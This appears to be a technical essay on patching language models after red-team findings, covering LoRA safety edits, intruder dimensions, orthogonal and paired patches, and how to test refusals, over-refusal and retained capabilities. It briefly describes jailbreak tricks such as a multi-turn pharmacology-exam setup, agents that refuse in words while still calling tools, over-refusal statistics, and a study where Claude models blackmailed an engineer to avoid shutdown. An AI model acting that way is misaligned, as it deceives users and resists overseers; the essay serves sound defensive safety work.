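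Forgetting here means how much fine-tuning raises the model's loss on text like its original training data. The number of intruder dimensions had a strong rank correlation with forgetting (0.97) on RoBERTa-base, a small model that classifies text, and a moderate one (0.59) on Llama-2-7B. The number did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the new task on either model.

To test whether intruder dimensions cause the forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the strongest one in each matrix. On Llama-2-7B, the percentage changes were:

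| Training data | LoRA rank | Strength kept | Task accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 16 | 90% | 0.0 | −10.5 |
| | | 70% | −2.7 | −28.2 |
| | | 30% | −15.0 | −46.5 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 90% | −0.8 | −5.2 |
| | | 70% | +0.5 | −15.5 |
| | | 30% | −0.1 | −33.3 |
| Code | 16 | 90% | +0.1 | −4.1 |
| | | 70% | −0.1 | −13.2 |
| | | 30% | −1.6 | −37.5 |

Shuttleworth and colleagues highlight the rank-256 result, where shrinking appears to have almost no downside. But safety patches usually have ranks closer to 16, where strong shrinking reduced accuracy on mathematics by 15%. In similar tests on RoBERTa, shrinking neighbouring singular vectors from the original model increased forgetting, so shrinking just any strong direction doesn't help. None of these tests involved refusals, so a team that shrinks a safety patch's intruder dimensions should check that the patch still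 stops attacks.

#### Six tasks in a row

Shuttleworth and colleagues then trained RoBERTa-base on six text-classification tasks in sequence. After each task they merged the LoRA edit into the weights and started a new one, which corresponds to adding a patch every round. Before testing an old task, they retrained its classification head, the small final layer that chooses the label, so the drops in performance can't be due to an outdated head.

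At every rank, models trained with LoRA lost performance on earlier tasks faster than fully fine-tuned models did, and those with the lowest ranks lost the most. Each task also added its own intruder dimensions. When models are trained on only one task, LoRA usually causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning.

#### Learning rate and α

When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained rank-8 edits at different learning rates, higher rates produced more intruder dimensions and more forgetting, though the final accuracies were similar. At the highest rates, LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning, even after training on a single task.

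They also compared setting $\alpha$ to twice the rank with fixing it at 8. Accuracy on the new task was again similar, but the fixed value produced intruder dimensions at every rank and more forgetting. LoRA scales each edit by $\alpha$ divided by the rank, so a fixed $\alpha$ scales down high-rank edits. Training then concentrated the change in fewer directions.

More training data increased the number of intruder dimensions at rank 8. Fixing $A$ with equal singular values and training only $B$ sharply reduced that number. When two patches work equally well, Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend the one with fewer intruder dimensions, which a team can count from the weights alone.

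### Can an edit be both orthogonal and an intruder?

The two groups seem to disagree. Mou and colleagues credit LoRA's mild side effects to directions nearly at right angles to the model's original ones, while Shuttleworth and colleagues attribute forgetting to directions that resemble none of the original ones. But they measure different vectors:

| | Mou and colleagues | Shuttleworth and colleagues |
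|---|---|---|
| Vectors | Leading input directions of the edit | Leading output directions of the edited weights |
| Compared with | The 8 leading input directions of the original weights | All the original output directions |
| A low cosine suggests | Protection | Harm |

The same edit can look safely orthogonal and still create an intruder dimension. Suppose the original matrix has 4,096 inputs and outputs, its largest singular value is 10, and most of the others are far smaller. The edit is $20\,uv^\top$, where $u$ contains equal parts of every original output direction and $v$ contains equal parts of every original input direction. The edit looks orthogonal because $v$ has a cosine of only 0.016 with each of the eight leading input directions. But the edited matrix's strongest output direction is now close to $u$, which resembles none of the original ones, so it is an intruder dimension.

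#### What the orthogonality measurement can show

Being orthogonal to the eight leading directions gives an edit only weak protection against interfering with the original matrix. A unit vector's squared cosines with all 4,096 original input directions add up to 1. If its cosine with each of the eight leading directions is 0.1, those eight account for only 8% of the total, and the other 92% lies along directions that the original matrix also uses. Mou and colleagues' derivation of non-interference requires the original matrix to have almost no effect outside its leading directions, which is rarely true of a language model's weights.

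Random directions would also have low cosines. Comparing eight directions with eight others gives 64 cosines. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, each is typically about 0.016, and the largest of the 64 is about 0.04. Mou and colleagues report the five matrices with the highest similarity, where the cosines are typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. Across all 192 matrices with 4,096 inputs in Llama-3.1-8B, the largest random cosine would be about 0.06, which is close to LoRA's values.

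The random starting matrix may explain most of this. A LoRA edit can respond only to input directions that are combinations of the rows of $A$, which begin as random vectors. Since $B$ starts at zero, the first training step leaves $A$ unchanged, and at a low learning rate $A$ may never move far. Full fine-tuning builds its first step from the layer's inputs, which are more likely to overlap with the directions the weight matrix already amplifies. Training still has some influence on LoRA edits. Mou and colleagues' Llama patches trained on finance and code overlapped more with the leading directions than the safety patch did, and they damaged general ability more.

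Changes in the model's internal activations are better evidence than a comparison of singular vectors, because they are measured directly on the inputs that matter. LoRA refusal training shifted activations less than full refusal fine-tuning did on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks, even though the LoRA edits had larger norms in most layers.

The difference in forgetting probably comes from the training conditions. In their main analysis, Mou and colleagues use rank 8 with $\alpha = 16$. This sets $\alpha$ to twice the rank, which produced fewer intruder dimensions. Their learning rate of 0.00001 is a fifteenth of the rate that Shuttleworth and colleagues used at the same rank, although rates for such different models aren't strictly comparable. Mou and colleagues also used little data in each round and taught related refusals, whereas the six classification tasks had little in common.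 Training patches at high learning rates on unrelated behaviours would probably give results closer to those of the six-task experiment.

### Keeping patches in separate subspaces

Some methods enforce separation between edits. Mou and colleagues cite O-LoRA, a 2023 method for learning a series of tasks. It freezes the earlier adapters and penalises overlap between their directions and those of the new one. On the input side, such a penalty is

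$$\sum_i \|A_i A_{\text{new}}^\top\|_F^2$$

It is zero only when every row of the new $A$ is at right angles to every earlier row. Independent random starts already come close to this. But if the training software reuses a random seed, two patches can start with identical $A$ matrices, so each patch should have its own seed.

#### How OrthAlign works

In *OrthAlign*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) separate the edits by output direction. They first train a harmlessness edit and compute its singular value decomposition. The leading output directions carry most of the edit's effect, so the method reserves these for it and confines the next edit to a set of trailing directions. It does this by replacing the next edit's gradient $G$ with $\hat U\hat U^\top G$, where the columns of $\hat U$ are those trailing directions.

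Lin and colleagues also have to choose how many trailing directions to release. These directions have almost no effect at first, but the next edit will make them stronger. To simulate this, they raise the singular values of the trailing directions to the average of the leading ones and measure how much of the first edit's benefit survives. By default, at least two thirds of the benefit must remain. In their example, the benefit score fell from 3.72 with the original 16 directions to 2.50 with 12 more, and a thirteenth would have taken it below the limit. A matrix with 4,096 output directions has room for 512 separate rank-8 patches, but this test suggests that interference can become a problem much sooner.

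Lin and colleagues trained a Llama-3 model for harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness. These are the shares of AdvBench's harmful requests that received a safe answer:

| Latest training stage | Ordinary DPO (%) | OrthAlign (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 66.5 | 88.1 |
| Truthfulness | 52.7 | 87.3 |

The share was 46.7% before this training and 90.4% after harmlessness training alone, so the later stages of ordinary DPO removed most of the gain. OrthAlign kept nearly all of it, and its final helpfulness and truthfulness scores were within a point of ordinary DPO's. This is good evidence that later training can undo a safety edit and that separation can help. But the experiment tested three different objectives rather than successive red-teaming rounds, and AdvBench's plain requests are easier to refuse than jailbreaks.

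The theory behind OrthAlign is weaker than its results. One theorem is meant to limit the loss of safety, but it sets an upper bound on the change in a score where higher is better, so it limits the improvement instead. Reversing the sign of the assumed curvature would give the intended limit. Another theorem shows that the largest singular value of the weights grows at most linearly with the number of edits, but this follows from capping the size of each edit and would hold without orthogonality.

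#### What orthogonality guarantees about outputs

Orthogonality can refer to an edit's entries, its input directions or its output directions, and each has different consequences.

If two edits are orthogonal when treated as lists of entries, their squared norms add, so 100 such edits of norm 0.5 have a combined norm of 5. Orthogonal edits can still act on the same input. For example, one edit could map the first input to the first output while another maps the same input to the second output.

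If two edits have orthogonal input directions, an input that lies entirely in one edit's directions doesn't trigger the other. Real inputs usually have components in both edits' directions. Suppose one edit adds $2x_1$ to a layer's output in the direction that promotes refusal, and another, trained to reduce over-refusal, subtracts $2x_2$. At the input $(1, 1)$ the two changes cancel, even though the edits' input directions are orthogonal.

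Orthogonal output directions prevent this kind of cancellation in the layer's output, but later layers can still mix the two changes. Llama models rescale the running total before each part of a layer. Suppose one patch contributes $(1, 0)$ to the total and another adds $(0, 3)$. If we ignore everything else in the total and rescale it to length 1, the first patch's contribution drops from 1 to 0.32. Edits in different layers also interact, because an earlier edit changes the inputs to later ones.

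If the edits' input directions are orthogonal to one another, and so are their output directions, the sum's largest singular value is no greater than that of the strongest single edit. For the 100 edits, it would be at most 0.5. This limits how strongly the combined edits can act on any one input, but it doesn't determine what the model will answer.

For repeated refusal patches, separating the inputs probably makes more sense than separating the outputs, because the patches for the pharmacology and veterinary jailbreaks need to respond to different prompts with the same behavior, refusal. If refusal depends largely on one output direction, requiring the patches to use different output directions would keep the second patch from using the most effective one.

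### SafePatching

*Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach to conflicts between edits. Its method, SafePatching, derives two opposing patches from the same harmful questions and answers. Training the model away from the harmful answers produces a safety patch, while training it towards them produces a patch that reduces over-refusal by weakening the model's tendency to refuse.

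Each patch keeps about 30% of its entries, mostly at random. To reduce conflict between the patches, the method also scores entries by their effect on the loss and keeps those that are important in one patch but not in the other. It then scales both patches and adds them to the model. The patches are sparse rather than low-rank, and for a 7-billion-parameter model, storing the pair so that it can be removed later would take several gigabytes.

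Zhao and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B-Chat over three rounds: drugs and weapons, animal abuse, and misinformation. Each round used 1,000 harmful examples from its own category and none from earlier rounds. The comparison methods train the model to unlearn harmful answers. These are averages over the three rounds:

| Method | Harmful answers (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | MT-Bench |
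|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.8 | 8.0 | 6.01 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.1 | 27.1 | 2.65 |
| Gradient ascent with mismatched answers | 3.8 | 18.5 | 3.95 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.0 | 99.5 | 2.88 |
| SafePatching | 8.4 | 4.3 | 5.99 |

SafePatching left more harmful answers than the other methods but was the only one that kept the model useful. Negative preference optimisation eliminated harmful answers by making the model refuse almost everything. The averages combine results from the first round through the last, so on their own they don't show whether protection was weakening by the end.

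Withdrawing only the safety patch from a SafePatching pair could leave the model far less safe than before the update. In a separate test on the same model, the over-refusal patch alone raised average jailbreak success from 24% to 81% on questions from the training set and from 21% to 86% on new questions. Operators therefore need to release and withdraw the two patches together.

### Choosing a policy

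For a modest number of rounds, I would retrain one patch on all the data. This keeps the rank fixed, prevents intruder dimensions from accumulating across rounds, and covers the old and new attacks together. If the first round takes 20 minutes, the sixteenth takes a little over five hours, which is acceptable for a planned release. Including old examples doesn't guarantee that old behaviour survives, though. It failed to preserve the toxicity fix when Arif and colleagues retrained their learned prefix.

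When an urgent fix can't wait for a full retraining run, the team can train a small additional patch on the new jailbreak and release it, then replace both it and the existing patch with a retrained one at the next scheduled update. This way, no more than one or two temporary patches need to coexist. Selecting a patch for each input makes more sense when customers need different policies, because the server can select by account instead of inferring the right patch from the prompt.

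## Testing the new behaviour and its effect on harmless requests

Papers on factual editing usually report three measures. Efficacy, or reliability, is the share of edits that produce the new answer to the prompt used for editing. Generality is the share that still produce it when someone rephrases the prompt. Locality is the share of unrelated prompts whose answers stay the same. Each has a counterpart for safety edits:

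| Measure | For a fact | For a safety edit |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The model places the Space Needle in Paris | The red team's original prompts no longer draw unsafe answers |
| Generality | It does so when the question is reworded | Rewordings, new jailbreaks and other languages don't either |
| Locality | Other landmarks stay where they were | Harmless requests still get useful answers, and other abilities survive |

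Generality is harder to define for safety edits than for factual ones. A question about the Space Needle has the same right answer however it is worded, but a safety edit has to make the model refuse attacks nobody has written yet while still answering harmless requests that look much like them.

### A test plan in order

The plan starts with quick tests that closely resemble the training data and moves on to tests that differ more from it, so a weak patch fails before the team has put much work into testing it.

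| Test | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| 1. Original failures | The edit is too weak, or a later edit has undone it |
| 2. Paraphrases | The edit responds to particular wording |
| 3. Harm types and attack families left out of training | It responds to one topic or one trick |
| 4. Other languages | It depends on English text |
| 5. Multi-turn and agent tasks | It covers only single written replies |
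| 6. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | It refuses too much |

The team should replay each original failure many times at the sampling settings its product uses. If the edited model still gives an unsafe answer 5% of the time, one try has only a 5% chance of catching the problem, while 20 tries have a 64% chance. The team should also replay failures from earlier rounds, since later edits can undo earlier ones.

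For the third test, the team should hold out whole attack families and whole harm types, because a random split of prompts puts the same attack techniques in both the training and test data. The team also needs more than one outside test set, because results on a single set can overstate how well a patch works. The LoRA patch that Mou and colleagues trained for Qwen2.5-7B cut attack success from 36.63% to 0.85% on SG-Bench, which applies six jailbreak techniques to harmful requests, but attack success on WildJailbreak was still 7.80% with the same patch.

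The 60 unsafe answers in Bengali after the multilingual edit showed that results in English are weak evidence about other languages. Conversations with several turns also need testing, because a user can set up the pharmacology exam in one message, have the model agree to mark it in the next, and ask for the dangerous part in a third. An edit trained on single messages may not work on the third message, which can look harmless by itself.

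### Agents that refuse in words and act anyway

An agent can write a refusal and carry out the request in the same turn. *Before Retrieval Begins* gave seven open models a tool for fetching web pages and 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant page. When the models called the tool for a harmful request, they also wrote a refusal 33.6% of the time. A test that checks only the text would count these cases as successful refusals. Fetching a page may do little harm in itself, but calling a tool that sends money or messages would cause the harm directly.

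The rank-16 edits in the same study were trained on written refusals, with no tool calls in the data. On three models, the refusals partly carried over to tool use. The share of harmful requests that led to a call fell from 70.3% to 50.7% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 84.5% to 29.7% on Hermes-3 and from 89.9% to 28.4% on Mistral-Nemo-12B, and these models still called the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. The other four models failed in ways that a chat test would have missed. Llama-3.2-3B's call rate on harmless requests fell to 80.7%, Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool for harmless requests, and Qwen2.5-7B produced tool-call tokens over and over. Each result comes from a single training run.

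Counting only the tool calls would also understate the harmful behaviour. Before any edit, Mistral-7B called the tool for 7.8% of the harmful requests, but it answered many of the others from memory. It gave harmful answers to 67.2% of the harmful requests overall.

### Why teacher-forced scores overstate success

A language model normally generates each token based on the prompt and the tokens it has already generated. In teacher-forced scoring, the tester places the correct answer after the prompt, runs the model once, and checks at each position whether the model's most likely next token matches the correct one. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, each prediction then depends on the correct earlier tokens instead of the model's own output, so one mistake can't lead to another.

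Suppose the correct answer is a ten-token refusal, but the model's own first token would be "Sure". The tester marks that token wrong, then feeds the model the correct opening, "I'm sorry, but I can't", after which almost any model can guess the rest. The model scores nine out of ten, yet a real user would get the harmful answer. This error especially affects refusals because, according to earlier work that *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites, the first token largely determines whether a model refuses.

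Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured the effect for factual edits. They scored six editing methods on three models, one edit at a time, first in the conventional way and then by letting the model answer freely. Average efficacy fell from 95.6% to 38.9% on their own dataset, QAEdit, which draws on three question-answering datasets. It also fell on the older ZsRE (from 95.6% to 43.8%) and CounterFact (from 96.5% to 55.7%) datasets, so the new questions weren't the main cause of the drop.

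The realistic test differs from the conventional one in four ways. Yang and colleagues added these differences one at a time on Llama-3-8B with 3,000 QAEdit questions, so each row in the table below keeps the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a fine-tuning method, and WISE, like GRACE, keeps its edits outside the original weights.

| Scoring | FT-M (%) | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) | GRACE (%) | WISE (%) |
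|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| With an instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Free generation instead of teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| A judge model instead of token matching | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| No cut at the correct answer's length | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

Scores for FT-M, ROME and MEMIT fell by 8 to 14 points without teacher forcing. They fell more, by 17 to 23 points, when the tester stopped cutting off the answer at the correct length. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. For example, when asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one model wrote Röntgen's full name repeatedly.

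A safety edit fails in the same way when the model opens with a refusal and then supplies the instructions. Testers therefore need to let the model finish and judge the whole answer, as Ikram and colleagues did for CrispEdit. The gap may differ in size for refusals, since all these tests used facts.

### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

A model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate. Suppose a team tests three versions of its assistant on 200 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones that resemble them:

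| Version | Unsafe answers | Attack success (%) | Harmless requests refused | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 60 | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| With the patch | 8 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 200 | 100 |

Only the last two columns show that the third version is useless. The patch's value also depends on the mix of requests the model receives. If 100,000 requests include 100 harmful ones and 2,000 harmless lookalikes, the patch prevents 26 unsafe answers and adds 60 mistaken refusals. This is worthwhile if the unsafe answers would have been poisoning instructions, but doubtful if they would have been crude jokes.

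XSTest is the usual small test of over-refusal. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes it as 250 safe prompts that appear unsafe, plus 200 unsafe prompts built on the same templates. A typical safe prompt is a question about how to kill a Python process. OR-Bench is larger and was built mostly automatically. The version in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* has 1,319 prompts, which one model built around toxic words and several other models checked.

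*Discern Truth from Falsehood* also reports over-refusal after rank-8 LoRA training on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 refusals. These are the shares of harmless prompts that the models refused, alongside the share of harmful prompts that still drew unsafe answers:

| Model | XSTest (%) | OR-Bench (%) | PHTest (%) | Unsafe answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 | 28 | 25 | 28 |
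| Qwen2.5-7B | 34 | 66 | 20 | 5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 21 | 41 | 15 | 7 |

PHTest, another automatically written set, has 3,269 prompts. Qwen2.5-7B refused 20% of the harmless prompts on one test and 66% on another, so a single over-refusal score can be very misleading. The training started from base models and taught them both to follow instructions and to refuse, so a small patch to a finished assistant might do less damage.

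Ordinary instructions are a much easier test. In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) pushed models towards refusal with a rank-1 edit to every matrix that writes a layer's output. On Yi-6B-Chat, refusals of harmful requests rose from 81.3% to 99.5%, and compliance with 512 everyday instructions fell only from 99.6% to 97.7%. That figure doesn't measure how the model would treat harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as those a pharmacology student might ask. A poor score on this test is still a clear warning. Qwen2.5-0.5B's compliance fell from 98.6% to 91.4%, so it failed to help with about one everyday request in twelve.

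Over-refusal tends to increase as models are made safer, because training on one prompt also affects similar ones. To first order, teaching a model to refuse one prompt raises its probability of refusing another in proportion to the similarity of the model's gradients on the two. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* found that this similarity is high between harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes, and that it hardly changes during training. Adding an earlier training stage that separates the model's internal representations of the two kinds of prompt cut OR-Bench refusals from 66% to 29% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 41% to 15% on Llama-3-8B. Unsafe answers rose by one or two percentage points, and Llama's ARC-C score fell from 56% to 51%. The added stage used XSTest's safe prompts, so OR-Bench is a fairer test of it than XSTest.

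A team can often detect a tendency to refuse harmless requests before the model actually refuses one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* adds up the probabilities the model gives to a fixed list of refusals. For an ordinary question about hurricanes, the total reached about 10% partway through training Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model's most likely answer can still be helpful at that point, but a small change to the prompt or the sampling might produce a refusal.

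A team comparing training recipes should train each one with several random seeds. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), over-refusal on unfamiliar data had a standard deviation between seeds of 8.8 to 19.6 points. Those models were classifiers of unsafe prompts, not chat assistants, but for either type of model, a five-point difference between two single runs is probably weak evidence that one recipe is better. The team also needs to test the exact patch file it intends to release.

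### Errors by automatic judges

Most of these rates come from labelling the answers with a model or a list of phrases. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that Llama Guard misses over-refusals because it correctly labels a refusal of a harmless question as safe content. The study instead searches answers for common refusal phrases, but this method makes different mistakes. A helpful answer could begin with "I'm sorry to hear your dog ate the tablets", and a model can avoid a question without using any phrase on the list.

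Even a suitable judge makes errors. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, GPT-4o agreed with a human reader on 86% of 400 answers, which leaves 56 disagreements. Errors like these matter most after a successful edit, when few unsafe answers remain. Suppose a judge catches 80% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 3% of safe ones. If the true unsafe rate falls from 30% to 1%, the measured rate falls from 26.1% to 3.8%, and about four in five of the remaining flags are false alarms. If $q$ is the measured rate, $s$ the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches and $f$ the share of safe answers that it flags, the true rate is

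$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Here the formula gives $(0.0377 - 0.03)/(0.80 - 0.03)$, or 1%. If the team had estimated $f$ as 3.5% instead of 3%, it would give 0.35%, so at low rates reading the answers is more reliable than correcting the total.

A hand audit can follow these steps:

1. Mix answers from the original and edited models, and hide which model wrote each one and how the judge labelled it.
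2. Read every flagged answer, or a large random sample if there are too many, plus a random sample of the unflagged ones.
3. Have two people label each answer independently, and a third settle disagreements.
4. Scale up the errors found in each sample. Two unsafe answers among 200 of 1,960 unflagged ones suggest that the judge missed about 20.
5. Calculate the judge's error rates separately for the two models, because the edit may have changed the style of the answers.

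The readers should also check the test prompts. In *ORFuzz* (2025), people vote on whether a query is harmful and whether the model refused it, with "not sure" counting as half a vote. A refusal counts as over-refusal only if the majority considers the query harmless. The team should also avoid scoring a patch with the classifier that filtered its training data, because training may have taught the model answers that the classifier wrongly accepts.

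### A disposition or a narrow reflex

A patch might teach the model to recognise dangerous requests, or only to refuse anything that looks like an exam. Varying the two features separately can distinguish these. Suppose the patched assistant refuses the following shares of requests about poisons:

| | Exam format (%) | Ordinary wording (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 98 | 60 |
| Harmless | 70 | 3 |

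The result in the top left cell looks excellent, but the patch has mostly taught the model to treat requests involving exams as suspicious. *Before Retrieval Begins* used a larger version of this design on 147 harmful requests, replacing the topic or the requested action with something neutral, or removing details such as "step by step". On average, changing the action altered the rate of tool calls by 19 points, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the details. Running such a test before and after an edit would show which features the edit made the model respond to.

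*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a good test score can hide a narrow change, although it did not study low-rank edits. Researchers at Anthropic further trained Claude models not to misbehave in fictional dilemmas, such as a chance to blackmail an engineer about to shut the model down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, and misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and with more of this data it fell to about 1%.

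Training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. A dataset in which the assistant advises users facing ethical dilemmas did better. Training on three million tokens of it gave the same test score as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies, and the resulting model also did best in the audit for overall misaligned behaviour.

Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem such as one particular jailbreak. The pharmacology-exam patch may be such a case, provided that the team claims only that it fixes the exam trick. If the trick works because the model fails to recognise dangerous requests in many settings, a patch trained on exams could fix the failure that the red team knows how to test for without fixing the others.

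The training data can also cover too few settings. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of chats without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues largely blame this for the model's misbehaviour as an agent. Adding tool definitions and more varied system prompts to the same requests made training more effective on the dilemmas, even though the tools were never useful. A team could add both to its patch data with little extra work.

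The team should also keep one test set that differs from the training data in both format and setting. Once it starts writing training examples to fix failures on that set, it needs a new one.

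## Testing whether unrelated capabilities survived

The pharmacology-exam patch should leave the assistant as good as it was at translating, debugging and everything else unrelated to poisons. If a team compares benchmark scores before and after the edit, a small test can show "no significant drop" even when the edit has damaged these abilities. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a non-inferiority test instead. The team decides in advance how large a loss it would accept, and the edit passes only if the data rule out a larger one.

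### How a non-inferiority test works

Suppose the original and edited models answer the same 1,000 questions. The edit turns 35 right answers wrong and 25 wrong answers right, so accuracy falls by one point. If the edit had no real effect on accuracy, each of the 60 changed answers would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and 35 or more would be losses about 12% of the time. The drop is therefore not significant at the usual 5% level, but the counts are compatible with a true loss of two points.

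The non-inferiority test has four steps:

1. Fix the margin, the questions and the scoring before running the edited model.
2. Run both models on the same $N$ questions with the same settings, and count the answers lost, $b$, and gained, $c$.
3. Calculate the change in accuracy, $d$, and its standard error, SE.
4. Subtract 1.645 standard errors from $d$ to get the one-sided 95% lower limit. The edit passes if the loss at this limit is smaller than the margin.

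The formulas for the third step are

$$d=\frac{c-b}{N},\qquad \text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{b+c}{N}-d^2\right)}$$

With the same rates of loss and gain, the result depends on the number of questions:

| Questions | Lost | Gained | Change (points) | Standard error | Lower limit | Within a 2-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7 | 5 | −1.0 | 1.73 | −3.8 | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 35 | 25 | −1.0 | 0.77 | −2.3 | Not shown |
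| 4,000 | 140 | 100 | −1.0 | 0.39 | −1.6 | Yes |

The drop on the 4,000 questions is also statistically significant. If losses and gains were equally likely, 140 or more of the 240 changed answers would be losses only about 0.6% of the time. The edit almost certainly did some harm, but less than the team had agreed to accept.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, give a real example of this from compressed models. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on about 25,000 questions after lowering the numerical precision of its attention. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points with a standard error of 0.19, which is very strong evidence of a loss. But the lower confidence limit is −1.1 points, so the change would still pass with a two-point margin.

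The standard error is this small only because both models answer the same questions. If the team treated the two scores as independent, the standard error at 70% accuracy would be $\sqrt{2\times0.7\times0.3/1000}$, or about 2 points. Showing that the one-point drop is within the margin would then take about 11,400 questions instead of 1,600. Even 1,600 is too few to plan on, because the measured drop will often be larger than the true one. If the true loss is one point, the test needs about 3,700 questions to give the edit an 80% chance of passing.

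### Choosing the margin

The margin should reflect the consequences of an error. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) audits models that choose between fixed options. It sets a two-point margin in advance but recommends a smaller one when a wrong action is much worse than a human review. By the same reasoning, an assistant that can send payments needs a smaller margin for tool use than for trivia.

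Choosing the margin after seeing the results makes the test almost meaningless. A team that saw the −2.3 above could announce a margin of 2.5 and pass. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models' activations, examined a seven-point margin that a reviewer suggested after the results were in, but labelled the analysis exploratory. A team that forgot to set a margin can report the smallest one its data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for a different kind of test. For the 1,000 questions, that margin is 2.3 points, and readers can decide whether it is small enough.

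### What the test suite should contain

An edit can damage one ability and spare another, so the team needs a separate result for each of these:

| Ability | Possible test | Damage to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro, plus questions that need a written answer | Facts that the model has lost or now withholds |
| Multi-step reasoning | MATH-500, GPQA | An early slip that ruins a long solution |
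| Code | LiveCodeBench, scored by running the programs | Code that looks right but fails |
| Instruction-following | IFEval | Ignored formats and word limits |
| Long context | Questions that combine distant parts of a document | Details missed or mixed up |
| Tool use | BFCL, plus harmless tasks with the product's own tools | Missing, malformed or endlessly repeated calls |
| Calibration | Confidence compared with accuracy | Too much or too little certainty |
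| Ordinary conversation | Blind comparison of replies to typical user prompts | Curt, repetitive or moralising replies |

Calibration can deteriorate while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and gives each answer a probability of 90%. After an edit, it is still right as often but gives each answer a probability of only 60%. The Brier score is the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the model's probability and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Here it doubles from 0.09 to 0.18. If the product uses the model's confidence to decide when to refer an answer to a person, it will refer far too many after the edit.

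Some tests detect damage sooner than others. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) perturbed models by increasing amounts and found mathematics and code among the more sensitive abilities. Retrieving a planted fact from a long document was the most robust, so passing that test alone is weak evidence that long-context ability survived. For factual edits to Llama-2-7B, Li and colleagues found that all the abilities they tested declined about equally. A safety edit may affect abilities less evenly. The pharmacology patch, for example, is more likely to affect chemistry than poetry.

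Saturated benchmarks, on which models already score close to 100%, detect damage poorly because the model gets most questions right by a wide margin. Even a hard benchmark contains many uninformative questions. When Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness, 5,604 of the 12,032 questions never changed between right and wrong. Removing these would almost halve the number of questions while still detecting 86% to 89% of the changes that two kinds of compression caused.

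I would be wary of trimming a benchmark this way for a safety edit. Compression acts much like noise and mainly changes low-confidence answers, but a refusal patch could make the model refuse a toxicology question that it had always answered correctly. Trimming also changes what the margin means. If the team removes 500 unchanged questions from the original 1,000, the same 35 losses and 25 gains go from a one-point drop to a two-point drop, so a two-point margin would have to widen to four points.

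Multiple-choice tests can miss damage because testers often score them by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A to D immediately after the question. An edited model can still give the highest probability to the right letter even if it would refuse, ramble or repeat itself in normal use. Each important ability therefore needs at least one test in which the model writes its whole answer.

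### A weight edit that passed its perplexity check

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, show how much damage a narrow check can miss. Their edit, which makes models less willing to follow orders to lie, changes only selected entries of the weight matrices, so it is sparse rather than low-rank.

To build it, they wrote pairs of prompts that ask for a false or a true answer to the same question, typically 25 pairs, and recorded how active each input to each weight matrix was. An input scores highly if it is much more active when the model reads an order to answer falsely. Multiplying that score by the size of each weight attached to the input gives a ranking, and the edit rescales the top 4% of weights in each matrix:

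$$W'_{ij} = (1+\alpha M_{ij})\,W_{ij}$$

Here $M_{ij}$ is 1 for a selected weight and 0 otherwise. At $\alpha=-1$ the edit sets the selected weights to zero, and at $\alpha=-1.25$ it reverses their signs and shrinks them to a quarter of their original size. On a benchmark where the model is instructed to deceive the user, Llama-3.1-8B's share of honest answers rose from 31.0% to 87.7%.

The researchers considered only edits that kept perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, below 1.15 times its original value. They also measured the selected edits' effect on other abilities:

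| Model | MMLU before (%) | MMLU change | Change on known questions | IFEval change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8 | −8.4 | −31.9 | −9.8 |
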